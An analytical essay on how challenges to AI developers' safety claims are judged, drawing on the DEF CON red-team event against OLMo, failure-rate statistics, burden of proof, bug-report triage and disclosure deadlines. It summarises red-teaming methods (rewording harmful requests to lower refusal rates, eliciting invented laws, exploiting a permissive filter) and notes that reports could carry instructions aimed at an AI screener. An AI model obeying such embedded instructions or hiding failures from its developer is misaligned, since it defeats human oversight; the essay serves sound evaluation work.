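Before the event, AI Village had promised that independent experts would settle disputes, but the vendor's own panel judged the reports. Its members came from Ai2 and its partner in OLMo's safety programme, the UL Research Institutes. According to AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants*, appeals would go to the event's organisers. McGregor and colleagues describe volunteers who helped participants argue their case, and a lot of negotiation at the panel's table, but no appeal that outsiders decided. The event was therefore a much better test of how to judge evidence than of an independent panel. The judges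 also had little to lose by accepting a report, unlike a company defending a commercial release.

#### What the judges looked for

AI Village's *Rubric* had three headings. Under *significance*, the judges asked whether the report described a violation of the card that warranted a change to the card or the model. Under *consistency*, they asked whether a published evaluation already covered the behaviour and, if so, whether the new results agreed with it. Under *evidence*, they asked how many prompts there were and how the reporter had sampled and altered them.

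The ideal report had good evidence of a violation in an area that nobody had tested. Participants could also dispute a published evaluation, but the standard of proof was higher. For example, Ai2 had tested OLMo with HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests whose cybercrime section covers only hacking, malware and CAPTCHAs (the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots). Anyone who claimed that OLMo readily wrote malware would be contradicting Ai2's result and could expect closer questioning, so it was easier to pick a kind of cybercrime that HarmBench left out.

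This rule makes sense up to a point, because a few contrary examples shouldn't outweigh a sound test with many requests that found a model refuses to write malware. But it also steered people away from the results that a developer relies on most. AI Village later saw this as a weakness. *Generative Red Team 3*, its announcement of the next event, explains that the organisers had assumed the evaluations behind the card were accurate, then found that faulty ones could give false assurance. At the new event, they would pay people for showing that an evaluation was incomplete or wrong.

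#### Why most reports came back

Hackers are used to proving a point with one demonstration, so many participants submitted a single prompt that had produced a harmful answer. The panel sent most reports back at the first stage because the flaw was not significant enough. The most common problem was that the reporter had produced an example of a known kind of failure without showing that anything was systematically wrong. The panel did the quick checks first because a full review of one report amounted to a small peer review.

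AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* explains that if a system behaves properly 99% of the time, finding a failure takes 100 tries on average. A single failure is therefore expected, and is no evidence that the true figure is lower than 99%.

After half a day of judging, the organisers changed the prizes. They raised the main bounty from $50 to $500 for reports that showed a need to change the card. They also added a $50 tier for a single valid prompt that produced a violation, partly to give newcomers a prize they could realistically win. The panel then reviewed all the reports again and paid more than 20 bounties, mostly for jailbreaks. Because participants could mass-produce jailbreaks and collect $50 for each, the panel then excluded jailbreaks from the lower tier and paid for them only if they qualified for the $500 bounty.

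One of the people this annoyed was Dustin Farley, a newcomer to AI. His *Generative Red Team 2 Review* reprints the panel's reply to an early report of his. The panel asked him to quote the passage of the model card that he was contradicting, and to give the card's failure rate alongside the one he had observed. His first $500 report began as 20 prompts, each of which he ran 25 times. The panel wanted more, and he eventually showed that altering the text of harmful requests in a certain way could cut the refusal rate from a nominal 90% to between 66% and 72%. Those figures went into the card. Another of his reports earned nothing because he ran out of time to count the results.

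Farley received $2,350, including $1,000 for the best body of work. McGregor and colleagues think he would not have persisted without the early $50 payments. They recommend that vendors keep some reward for single examples, with limits.

#### The legal-advice finding

The prize for best single report went to Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, he recalls realising that he was supposed to attack the card rather than the model. The card did not mention legal advice, but it described the model's purpose so broadly that a reader could take legal advice to be included.

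He first tried common legal fallacies, but he had to read every answer closely to see whether it was wrong. He then asked the model to summarise laws that didn't exist. Any summary would be false, so he no longer had to check it against real law. The model produced summaries, and included a bill number for an imaginary Nevada act on "AI sanitation". He submitted eight prompts, with statistics on how often each one worked. The panel told him he was close but needed 20, so he wrote 12 more. The vendor then added a warning to the card that the model might accidentally give professional advice and was no replacement for a qualified professional.

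The new warning didn't stop the model from inventing laws. Ai2 had already ruled out legal advice in another document, which the participants hadn't seen. A warning is still useful, since lawyers have submitted court papers citing cases that chatbots made up. But a company could answer every challenge this way, disclaiming one use after another while still selling the model as general-purpose.

McGregor and colleagues call it *denylisting* when a vendor allows every use until somebody shows that it is unsafe. Under *allowlisting*, the vendor lists the uses it supports, and users should assume that all others are unsupported. McGregor and colleagues think a mixture of the two is probably best. Allowlisting is useful to a challenger because every use on the list is a claim that the vendor has to justify.

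While processing reports, the judges also found that the organisers had connected WildGuard to OLMo more permissively than the panel expected. When the filter caught a harmful request, it sent the request back to OLMo with added instructions to refuse, whereas a stricter setup would have guaranteed a refusal. This made jailbreaks easier, and participants could not see how the filter was connected. A challenger who reports a failure in a commercial product may face the same problem, because the company can reply that the fault lay in one configuration. That reply is fair only if the company's claim was about a different configuration.

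### How many failures are enough

Suppose a developer states in its card that a model fails on at most 1% of a defined set of requests, say a long published list of requests for help with cyberattacks. A failure means that the model gives the help. A challenger draws 400 requests at random from the list and gets ten failures. If the true rate were exactly 1%, she would expect four. The probability of ten or more is

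P(10 or more) = 1 − Σ C(400, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(400 − *k*), summed over *k* = 0 to 9

which comes to about 0.8%. If the true rate were lower than 1%, the probability would be smaller still. So either something rare has happened or the claim is false.

The 0.8% is not the probability that the claim is true, which also depends on how good the developer's own evidence was. For that reason, AI Village is partly right to set a higher standard for contradicting a published evaluation. The challenger also hasn't shown that the true rate is 2.5%, because at the usual 95% confidence level her result is consistent with any rate from a little over 1% to about 4.5%.

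Now suppose that she made 5,000 attempts and picked out the ten that failed. If the attempts were random draws, the failure rate was 0.2%. A model that failed 1% of the time would have failed about 50 times, so her evidence supports the developer. But if she submits only the ten conversations, nobody can tell this case from the earlier one.

#### Why the log matters

At DEF CON, the software recorded every prompt and output, so participants couldn't hide attempts that the model had handled well. Even so, the panel spot-checked reports and found several in which the argument didn't match the data.

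A challenger's log has to include every test they ran, even those that didn't support the challenge. Suppose someone runs 100 separate batches of 400 random requests against a model that really does fail 1% of the time. The chance that at least one batch contains ten or more failures is about 54%. They could submit that batch alone, with a complete record of it, and the result would look sound.

Outside an organised event this is hard to enforce, because a challenger can use several accounts or run an open model on their own computer. It is easier to have the developer or an adjudicator repeat the test, drawing new requests from the same list and following the challenger's procedure. The repeat should be larger than the original, because a model that truly fails 2.5% of the time would produce ten or more failures in only about half of all samples of 400.

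AI Village warned before the event that "lying with statistics is possible on both sides". A developer can also run an evaluation several times and publish only the best result, or fill the evaluation with easy requests. If challengers have to disclose all their attempts, developers should too.

A claim about an average can be true even if the model does worse on questions about one group. The developer of OLMo had written that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. Shea-Blymyer asks whether a refusal rate of 90% for questions about left-handed people should lead to a change in such a card. That rate wouldn't disprove a claim about the average. But the vendor's panel had encouraged participants to look for this kind of gap, and one that put a particular group at risk could well justify adding a line to the card.

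#### What counts as one draw

Farley ran each of his 20 prompts 25 times, which gave him 500 outputs. A prompt that works once tends to work again, so these outputs were not independent. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of outputs by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of runs per prompt and *r* measures how alike the results of the same prompt are, from 0 to 1. If *r* were 0.5, Farley's 500 outputs would be equivalent to about 38 independent ones. The panel therefore had good reason to ask for more prompts rather than more repeats. Farley himself came to think that a solid case needed at least 100 different prompts.

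The number of prompts needed also depends on how far the model falls short. If the promised failure rate is 5%, four failures in 20 random draws would be strong evidence against it, because the chance of seeing at least that many would be about 1.6% if the true rate were 5%. Twenty prompts were enough for Shea-Blymyer because the model failed on them so often. Testing a promised failure rate of 1% takes hundreds of prompts.

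Judges also have to decide which outputs are failures. McGregor and colleagues found that whether an output was a failure sometimes depended on why the user wanted the information, or on a country's laws and taboos. On the second day, the organisers made participants submit in English because the judges had struggled to grade Japanese and Korean. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) notes that the judges worked nonstop through the weekend and assessed every report by hand.

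Software can grade the answers, but small grading errors matter a great deal when the claimed failure rate is low. If an automatic grader wrongly marks 2% of acceptable answers as failures, a model that truly fails 1% of the time would appear to fail about 12 times in 400 instead of 4, and the challenger would accuse an honest developer. A person should therefore read each alleged failure before anyone relies on the total. If the grader misses real failures, the model looks safer than it is. A challenger who suspects this should ask to see a sample of the answers that passed.

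#### "Never" and "none so far"

If a developer claims that a model never does something, one counterexample refutes the claim. The challenger only has to prove that it happened on the version and settings that the claim covers. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), for example, offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got GPT-5 to answer all ten of its biological and chemical safety questions, regardless of how many other prompts had failed.

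The Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched in March sets a different standard. A report of a prompt injection qualifies only if the attack works at least half the time. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this threshold far too high because a single success can cause substantial damage. An attack that works one time in 20 would not qualify, but someone who tried it on 60 people would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The programme's rules do leave room for less reliable attacks if the impact is high. OpenAI's staff also have to be able to reproduce what they pay for, but anybody can reproduce an attack that works 5% of the time by running it a few hundred times.

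Suppose a developer tests a model on 300 random requests and it handles all of them properly. If the true failure rate were 1%, this would still happen about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). The test therefore rules out failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not rates much lower than that.

Medical researchers have a shortcut for this called the *rule of three*. If none of *n* patients has a particular side effect, the upper limit on its rate is about 3/*n*. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes using the rule when a side effect does not appear in a drug's trials. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also raises the question of how thorough the methods for detecting the harm were, which is just as relevant to AI. Three hundred clean results mean little if the grader would have missed a failure. The results also apply only to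 requests like the ones in the test, and an attacker doesn't choose requests at random.

Outsiders can use the rule of three to challenge a claim without access to the model. They divide three by the number of clean tests and compare the result with the claimed failure rate. For example, 300 clean tests support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, but a developer would need about 3,000 to claim a rate below 0.1%.

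### Who has to prove what

If the developer does no more testing and the challenger has no failures to show, nobody knows whether the true failure rate is 0.05% or 0.5%, and the side with the burden of proof loses the dispute.

The developer should have to prove a claim of safety, because it chose to make the claim and can run more tests to support it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise argues that developers should be responsible for demonstrating safety, while governments build the capacity to check their claims. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises much of the work on AI safety cases for treating a system as safe because its developer couldn't find problems with it at release. It contrasts this with aerospace, where engineers test how engine parts withstand bird strikes, but the argument for safety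 rests on decisions they made throughout the design. On this view, a developer that has found no failures still has to explain why there shouldn't be any.

A challenger to a safety claim should only have to show that the evidence doesn't support the conclusion, not that the model is dangerous. For example, the sample may have been too small, or the developer may have tested a different configuration from the one it sells. In a safety case, such a specific reason for doubt is called a defeater. The developer can then produce better evidence or make a weaker claim.

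A developer that states its threshold and level of confidence in advance tells everyone how much testing will be enough. Otherwise critics could go on demanding more tests forever, since no amount of testing proves that a model is harmless. A challenger should also have to identify which step in the developer's argument fails, because a developer can't answer general unease.

An accusation of breach is different because it is a charge against people and may lead to a penalty. The challenger alleges that a company skipped a test its framework required, or misled the public about having done it. No company can prove that it has never broken any of its rules, so the accuser should have to start by identifying the rule, what happened and when. People may also disagree about what the rule requires, as they did over the wording of OpenAI's framework.

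The company usually holds the relevant records, so if outsiders had to prove a breach in full, it could protect itself by publishing very little. It would be fairer for the adjudicator to ask the accuser only for enough evidence to call for an explanation, and then ask the company for its records. If the company refused without a good reason, the adjudicator could count that against it. If it produced the records and the evidence was still evenly balanced, the accusation should fail.

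The same facts can support both kinds of challenge. In a 2024 review, Anthropic reported that some of its tests had been weak. An outsider who had known this when the tests were run could have argued that they didn't support the company's conclusions, and Anthropic would have had to defend those conclusions or test again. To accuse it of a breach, she would also have had to show that its policy required stronger tests.

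Coordinated Flaw Disclosure divides the burden in a similar way, since the reporter supplies the samples and a vendor that calls them unrepresentative may have to show the panel its own data. Under the rules of OpenAI's safety bounty, by contrast, "the burden of proof is on the researcher" to show that a less reliable result isn't a fluke. That rule is reasonable for a bounty, because a company can decide what it wants to pay for, but it would be a poor way to decide whether a safety claim is true. If OpenAI claimed that fewer than 1% of attempts at a certain kind of prompt injection succeed, an attack of that kind that worked 5% of the time might earn no bounty, but the company would still need to explain how the result fits its claim.

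## Sorting submissions when there are too many

Triage is a way to ration the time of the few people who can judge whether a jailbreak defeats a safeguard or whether a step in a risk report's argument fails. Most of them have other work, and rules about who has to prove what are of little use if nobody has time to read the evidence.

### What a quick screen saves and loses

Suppose a developer receives 1,000 reports, of which 50 are valid, and a full review takes eight hours. Reviewing everything takes 8,000 hours, or 160 hours for each valid report. Now suppose that a reviewer first spends one hour on each report, and that this screen passes 90% of the valid reports and 10% of the invalid ones. Then 45 valid and 95 invalid reports go on to full review, and the total is

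1,000 × 1 + 140 × 8 = 2,120 hours

or about 47 hours for each valid report. But the other five valid reports are now somewhere among 860 rejects.

Giving every rejected submission a full review would take 6,880 hours, which is more than the screen saved. Reviewing a random tenth of them would take 688 hours but miss all five valid reports about 59% of the time. Such audits are more useful for measuring how often the screen makes mistakes than for finding missed reports. A developer could also measure this by slipping reports it already knows to be valid into the queue and counting how many are rejected.

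Letting challengers ask for a second look is better, because someone with a valid report usually understands it better than a reviewer who read it for an hour. Suppose all five people whose valid reports were rejected ask for one, along with a fifth of those whose invalid reports were rejected. A second reviewer as accurate as the first would screen 176 reports and pass four or five valid ones and about 17 invalid ones. This would add roughly 350 hours and raise the total work per valid report from 47 to 50 hours. The second reviewer should be a different person, because these figures assume that the first one's mistakes aren't repeated. The challenger also needs to know why her report was rejected so that she can answer the objection.

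Some of the five won't bother to ask, and their reports may be the ones that matter most. A hurried reviewer is likely to reject whatever looks unfamiliar, which could include a kind of failure the developer has never considered. Reports that allege very serious harm should therefore face a lower bar at the first screen.

### What happened to curl

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps thirty billion installations in phones, cars and other devices. A security team of seven handled reports of flaws in it. The project began paying for them in April 2019, and over the next seven years it confirmed 87 vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000, according to its founder, Daniel Stenberg, in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*. Of the first 477 reports, about 15% described real vulnerabilities, 19% described other bugs, and 65% described neither. The team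 could dismiss most of the bad ones in minutes. Long, well-written reports that happened to be wrong took much more work, and language models made those easy to produce.

In 2025 the share of reports to curl that were confirmed as real vulnerabilities fell below 5%. Three or four people each spent half an hour to three hours on every report, so the team spent 30 to 240 hours for each real vulnerability. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl. In one week that summer, the team received eight worthless reports.

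The curl project stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026. Stenberg suspected that money was a large part of the problem, although other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, had seen no similar rise. curl moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub, then returned to HackerOne on March 1, still without rewards (Stenberg, *curl security moves again*, 2026).

By April the junk had almost disappeared. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that the team was confirming 15 to 16% of them. When someone online asked what the project had done, Stenberg, posting as bagder (2026), replied that "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". The end of the project's bounty can't explain the wider trend, because people from more than 20 other projects, including Firefox and Python, told him they were seeing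 it too.

### When the reports are right

Reviewers would have more work if more of the reports were valid. Suppose half of the 1,000 reports in the earlier example were valid. The same screen would pass 450 valid reports and 50 invalid ones, and the whole process would take 5,000 hours instead of 2,120. The time spent per valid report would fall to about 11 hours, but there would be ten times as many flaws to fix.

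Something like this happened to curl, which by late spring was receiving more than one report a day. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg objects to the advice to disregard reports made with AI, since that would leave real vulnerabilities in place. He had to check each claim and, when a claim proved correct, write a patch, work out when the flaw had first appeared and draft an advisory. In June he announced that curl would accept no vulnerability reports in July (*curl summer of bliss*, 2026).

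The break went well for the maintainers. Stenberg reported in *What the bliss taught us* (2026) that no emergency occurred and nobody bought a support contract to keep access to the team. When the break ended, he did not yet know whether attackers had gained from it, but he said he would be surprised if they had. On September 15, Luna Tong, a researcher at Anthropic, reported one of the worst flaws in curl for a long time. Under rare conditions, a malicious server could use it to run its own code on a user's machine. The team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. If Tong had found it at the start of July, her report would have waited a month. The release also fixed 21 other vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026).

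Since October 26, curl has handled all but its serious flaws in public, as Stenberg describes in *Scrutinize our assessments*. Anyone can comment on a report, and the team will reconsider its assessment if someone makes a convincing argument against it. This gives attackers a little more time to use the minor flaws, but it spreads the work and lets outsiders catch mistakes in triage. The team also considered dismissing every low-severity report, but decided against it because reporters can appeal to the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) programme, which runs the public catalogue of software flaws. Somebody else would then list the flaw anyway. Outsiders have no similar body to appeal to when an AI developer turns away a valid challenge.

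Reports to the security list for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, rose from two or three a week to between five and ten a day in about two years. Willy Tarreau, one of its maintainers, said most were now correct and that the list had needed more people to handle them (quoted in Willison, 2026). Duplicates had started arriving every day. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable" because people were finding the same bugs with the same tools, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. Duplicates waste a reviewer's time, but they also help with setting priorities. If five researchers find the same jailbreak in a week, attackers can probably find it too, and the developer should move it up the queue.

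Submissions to Bugcrowd, a bug bounty platform whose clients include OpenAI, more than quadrupled over three weeks in March, and most were false or of low quality, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Some open-source maintainers have begun banning people who send bad AI-generated reports, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026).

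The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that had paid curl's rewards, stopped taking new submissions that spring. HackerOne said the balance between finding flaws and being able to fix them had shifted, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. The JavaScript platform Node.js, which relied on the same fund, then paused its own rewards, as its *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* explains.

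Public databases have backlogs too. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the National Vulnerability Database, where analysts add severity scores and lists of affected products to CVE records. Submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST processed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind (NIST, 2026). In April 2026 it stopped trying to analyse every record and began giving priority to those that meet certain criteria. It lists the rest as "lowest priority" and has moved its unprocessed records from before March into a "Not Scheduled" category. Because the criteria may miss important records, anyone can email NIST to ask for a particular one to be analysed, and NIST will consider the request as resources allow. Users of the database can see which records haven't been analysed, whereas a challenger who sends a report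 to an AI developer usually can't tell whether anyone has read it.

### Eighteen million fake comments

A large number of submissions can also mislead officials if they treat the count as evidence. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million public comments on whether to repeal its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, later found that nearly 18 million were fake, according to Law&Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments*.

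About 8.5 million of the fake comments used real people's names and details without their consent. An industry group, Broadband for America, spent $4.2 million on the campaign for repeal that produced them, or about 50 cents a comment. Marketing firms were supposed to find supporters by offering rewards such as discounted children's films. Instead, firms copied names they already held (Arbel, 2021). One comment carried the name of a man who had died seven years earlier. On the other side of the debate, a single college student in California apparently submitted about 7.7 million comments, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*.

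Insurance Journal (2023) reported that three of the marketing firms settled for a total of $4.4 million and that three more agreed in 2023 to pay $615,000. James found no evidence that the broadband companies had directly known of the fraud, but they did want a high volume of comments. One industry executive had written that the commission's chairman should be able to "talk about the large number of comments supporting his position".

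A regional air-quality agency in California had a similar problem in 2025, when it received more than 20,000 emails opposing a plan to charge fees on gas appliances. The emails came through a company that sells AI-assisted advocacy, according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Planning Magazine reports that the agency contacted roughly 175 of the senders. Five answered, and three of them said they hadn't written. Even if those five were typical, a sample this small is consistent with anything from about 15% to 95% of the emails being fake. The board rejected the plan by seven votes to five.

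An AI developer can avoid most of this by ignoring how many submissions make the same point. A working jailbreak is equally good evidence whether one person or a million report it, and repeating a bad argument against a risk report doesn't make it better. The number does matter when the dispute is about how common a harm is, for example if thousands of users say that a chatbot encouraged their delusions. The developer could then check a sample of those users' conversations in its own logs, with their permission, and would learn more than it would by emailing them.

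### Templates and automatic reproduction

A template is the easiest remedy. According to Tom's Hardware, reports to the kernel's maintainers must be concise, use plain text, and include a verified way to reproduce the bug. Stenberg also wants a person to write the first paragraph, because he thinks anyone who can't explain a flaw in a few sentences doesn't understand it yet. A template for safety challenges could require the exact wording of the claim, the model version, and a log of every attempt, so a clerk could return an incomplete report within minutes.

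However, a language model can fill in any form, so a complete report no longer shows that someone took care over it. A strict template also excludes people who know that something went wrong but not how it happened. The woman with the faked photograph can't supply steps to reproduce it. Someone who objects to the reasoning in a risk report has no such steps either, and needs a different form to explain which part of the reasoning fails and why.

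Automatically trying to reproduce reported flaws removes many false reports before a person sees them. Proposed changes to curl's code already have to pass about 200 automated checks before a maintainer spends any time on them. A developer could similarly run a challenger's prompts many times on the version she named and record how often they work. AI has made this more practical, because writing a reliable test for a flaw used to be hard and now takes Stenberg's reporters "a prompt or two".

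A system that checks submissions by reproducing them can't handle claims about conduct or arguments about risk. It can also miss real flaws that appear only occasionally, unless it tries each prompt hundreds of times. And reproducing a behaviour doesn't show that it matters. Stenberg complains of reports in which an AI has found a strange combination of options that does misbehave but that nobody would ever use. Somebody still has to decide whether the behaviour contradicts the developer's claim.

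### Reputation and rate limits

HackerOne lowers a reporter's score when a project closes their report as not applicable. Stenberg found that this worried experienced users a little but hardly worried newcomers, who could open another account the next week. Node.js went further and required reporters to have a minimum score to submit a report.

Past success predicts future success to some extent. Of curl's first 69 paid reports, 25 came from Harry Sintonen. But the 69 payments went to 27 people, so 27 of the reports, or 39%, came from someone who had never been paid for a flaw in curl before. Some of these people may have had good records elsewhere, but a rule that admitted only people with a record at curl would have kept them all out. Reputation is therefore better for deciding which reports to read first than which to read at all.

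If the developer decides which challenges succeed, and each rejection lowers the challenger's score, the developer can silence a persistent critic by rejecting a few of her challenges. Only an adjudicator's decision, or a finding that she made up her evidence, should lower her score.

A rate limit caps how many reports one person can submit in a given period. It makes flooding the team with reports less convenient and encourages people to send their best finding first. But it also holds back the most productive researchers, who may have 20 real flaws to report after a week of automated testing. Stenberg's approach is better for them. He asks people with several findings to contact the team first and agree on a list or a slower pace. A limit should also have an exception for urgent reports, given what might have happened if Tong had found her flaw in July. A limit works only if people can't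 easily invent identities, so a limit of one comment per name would not have stopped the student who sent millions of them.

### Deposits

Suppose a challenger pays a deposit *D*. If the developer accepts her report, she gets the deposit back with a reward *B*, and otherwise she loses it. If her chance of acceptance is *p*, her expected gain is

*p* × *B* − (1 − *p*) × *D*

Submitting a report is profitable on average only if the chance of acceptance, *p*, is greater than *D*/(*B* + *D*), where *B* is the reward and *D* is a deposit forfeited if the report is rejected. With a reward of $500 and a deposit of $125, the chance of acceptance must be above 20%. Someone who mass-produces reports with a 2% chance of acceptance would lose an average of $112.50 on each, whereas without the deposit they would gain an average of $10.

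The effort of writing a report used to discourage weak submissions much as a deposit does. If a report takes work worth *c*, the threshold becomes (*D* + *c*)/(*B* + *D*). With no deposit, a $500 reward and $100 of work, the threshold is again 20%. If AI cuts the work to $1, it falls to 0.2%, and nearly any report is worth sending for the submitter. A deposit of about $125 would restore the old threshold.

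But the formula treats a dollar lost as equal to a dollar won, which is much less true for someone who is short of money. If losing a dollar hurts a challenger four times as much as winning one helps, the $125 deposit counts as $500, and she needs at least a 50% chance of success to make submitting worthwhile. She might withhold a report with a 40% chance while a richer person submits one with a 25% chance. Someone who can't afford the $125 can't submit at all. First-time challengers also don't know their chances. Farley learned what the DEF CON panel wanted by sending it reports that weren't good enough, and he might not have done so if each one had required a $125 deposit.

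Most challenges to safety claims carry no reward. If the reward *B* is zero, the threshold is 100%, so nobody would submit for the money. Anyone who still submitted would have another reason, such as concern for the public or a wish to damage a competitor. A deposit also doesn't deter a campaign with millions of dollars to spend on a few dozen elaborate objections.

Stenberg considered charging a fee to submit reports to curl but decided against it, because international payments and refunds would create work and some people with real findings would stay away. An AI developer that charges a fee should not hold the money itself, since it would profit from each rejection. An independent body could hold the money as a deposit, return it unless the report was fabricated or careless, and waive it for anyone who can't afford to pay. This would still deter mass submission, but deciding which reports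 were careless would take up some of the time the deposit was supposed to save.

### AI screening

An AI model can read 1,000 reports in the time it takes a person to read one. It can group duplicates, check that a challenger has quoted a system card correctly, and pick out reports that mention serious harm. Judging whether a finding matters seems to be harder. In May, someone with access to Anthropic's Mythos model ran it on curl's code, and it listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, Stenberg and the team agreed with one. Mythos was looking for flaws rather than sorting reports, but both tasks require judging severity. Stenberg finds both AI tools and human reporters bad at this.

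Safety challenges are also difficult for an AI to screen. A jailbreak report contains text designed to make a model misbehave, and a dishonest challenger could include instructions to pass the report. A developer would probably use its own model as the screener, which is a poor choice if the challenge is that the model hides things from its developer. The same model would likely repeat its mistake on a second review, and if several developers used it, they could all wrongly reject the same valid report. A model could reasonably order the queue and merge duplicates, but a person should check any rejection that a challenger disputes.

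## Deadlines, publication and secrecy

AI developers can usually leave a challenge unanswered. In software security, finders make that harder by announcing a publication date in their first message.

### The disclosure clock

Suppose the student with the jailbreak emails the developer on March 1 and says she will publish in 90 days, on May 30. The developer should first acknowledge the report so she knows it arrived. If the developer doesn't reply, she can turn to a coordinator such as CERT. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) covers flaws the company finds in other people's software. From January 2027, Anthropic will aim to contact a coordinator after 15 days of silence instead of 30. After replying, the developer uses the remaining time to reproduce the problem, fix it and test the fix. The student publishes on May 30, whether or not the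 problem has been fixed.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software, including Google's own, set the best-known deadline of this kind. From 2021 it gave makers 90 days to release a fix, then gave users another 30 days to install it before publishing the details of the flaw. In an example from Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a maker releases a fix on day 47 and Project Zero publishes the details on day 77. A maker about to miss the 90-day deadline could ask for 14 more days if a fix was on the way. The deadline was seven days for flaws that attackers were already using.

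Project Zero replaced this policy on November 13, 2026. Silvanovich (2026) explains in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team now publishes 90 days after the report, with no grace period and no extra time for installation. The limit falls to 60 days on February 2, 2027 and to 30 days on January 3, 2028. AI has made attackers more likely to find the same flaw, and they can now work out an attack from a fix almost as soon as the fix is released. Project Zero also finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, so it no longer has time to negotiate over each one.

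The new rule gives makers more reason to release fixes quickly. Previously, users had 30 days to install a fix, whether it came out on day 10 or day 85. Now they have 80 days if it comes out on day 10 and five if it comes out on day 85.

Many makers do not yet resolve flaws fast enough to meet the shorter limits. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists 57 reports from 2026 that makers had resolved by November 3. Makers resolved 36 of these within 60 days, but only 19 within 30 days. These figures overstate the makers' speed because they exclude the slowest cases, which were still open. Six flaws were past their deadline, five of them in Google's own Android or Pixel products.

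From January 1, 2027, Anthropic will also shorten its deadlines, giving makers 30 days instead of 90 for serious flaws and 45 days for the rest. This policy doesn't bind Anthropic when someone else reports a jailbreak in Claude, but a challenger could reasonably ask the company to accept the deadlines it sets for others.

### Do deadlines work?

Before Project Zero existed, its researchers spent more than a decade letting makers choose when to publish. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. The record with deadlines is much better. Project Zero (2019), in an FAQ last updated in July 2025, counts 1,927 flaws since February 2015. Makers fixed 1,629 (85%) within 90 days and another 238 within the grace period. The team published the remaining 60 (about 3%) without a fix.

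Four-fifths of the flaws that were not fixed by the first deadline were fixed by the second. Some of those fixes were probably just waiting for a monthly update, but the pattern suggests that makers work to the date they are given. Project Zero also says that one maker became 40% faster at responding over seven years and that another doubled how often it released updates. Security teams were improving anyway, so these figures don't show how much of the change came from deadlines. Google, which runs Project Zero, is also harder to ignore than a student, so a student's deadline might have less effect.

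Project Zero concludes that publishing a handful of unfixed flaws makes little difference to attackers in the short term, while the pressure to meet deadlines makes everyone safer in the long term. The team argues that a typical report describes only one part of a working attack, and that anyone skilled enough to build the rest could have found another flaw. Fixes also tend to arrive soon after a missed deadline.

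That reply was more convincing before AI made it easy to turn a report into an attack. The makers that Project Zero consulted for its 2026 policy warned that cutting the deadline all at once would expose users while makers were still learning to work faster. They also feared that they would fix flaws reported by Project Zero before worse ones reported by other people, or give up on deadlines they couldn't meet. Project Zero therefore phased in the cuts.

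The reply is even weaker for jailbreaks, because a jailbreak may be a paragraph of text that anyone can paste into a chatbot with no further engineering. But the student can contest the developer's claim without publishing that paragraph. She could publish the chatbot version she tested, the number of attempts and the number that succeeded, and withhold the wording until the developer has fixed the filter.

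When a maker says a report is invalid or that it won't fix the problem, Project Zero publishes the technical details immediately, reasoning that something the maker doesn't consider a security problem needs no secrecy. This rule is useful because it discourages makers from dismissing reports carelessly. For AI, it would need an exception for material that is dangerous whatever the developer thinks of it. Project Zero itself makes rare exceptions to its deadlines, which it had extended in 10 of 2,103 cases.

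### When several makers share a flaw

When a jailbreak works on several companies' models, someone has to decide whose timetable to follow. Suppose ten companies share a flaw and each independently has a 95% chance of fixing it by the deadline. The chance that all ten finish on time is only about 60%. Waiting for the slowest company also allows more time for a leak. If each company independently has a 1% chance of leaking the flaw, the chance of at least one leak is about 10%.

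CERT handles many such cases. It usually publishes 45 days after it first tries to contact the makers, whether or not they have a fix, but it can allow longer. One of its AI cases took about four months. In 2023 researchers at Trail of Bits, a security company, found that some graphics chips from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination left data in memory where another program could read it. On a shared machine, an attacker could reconstruct much of a chatbot's replies to someone else. CERT began coordinating with the major chip makers in September 2023, and the details came out in January 2024. By then Apple had fixed some newer chips but not all the older ones.

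In that case, the chatbot's developer couldn't have repaired the chips, so a report sent only to the developer would have gone to the wrong company. A fix may also have to pass through several companies. Willis (2025), announcing a trial at Project Zero, says the maker of a component may have a fix ready long before phone makers put it in their products. Under the trial, Project Zero announces the maker, the product and the date the deadline expires within about a week of each report, but gives no technical details. Companies that use the component can then ask its maker about the fix.

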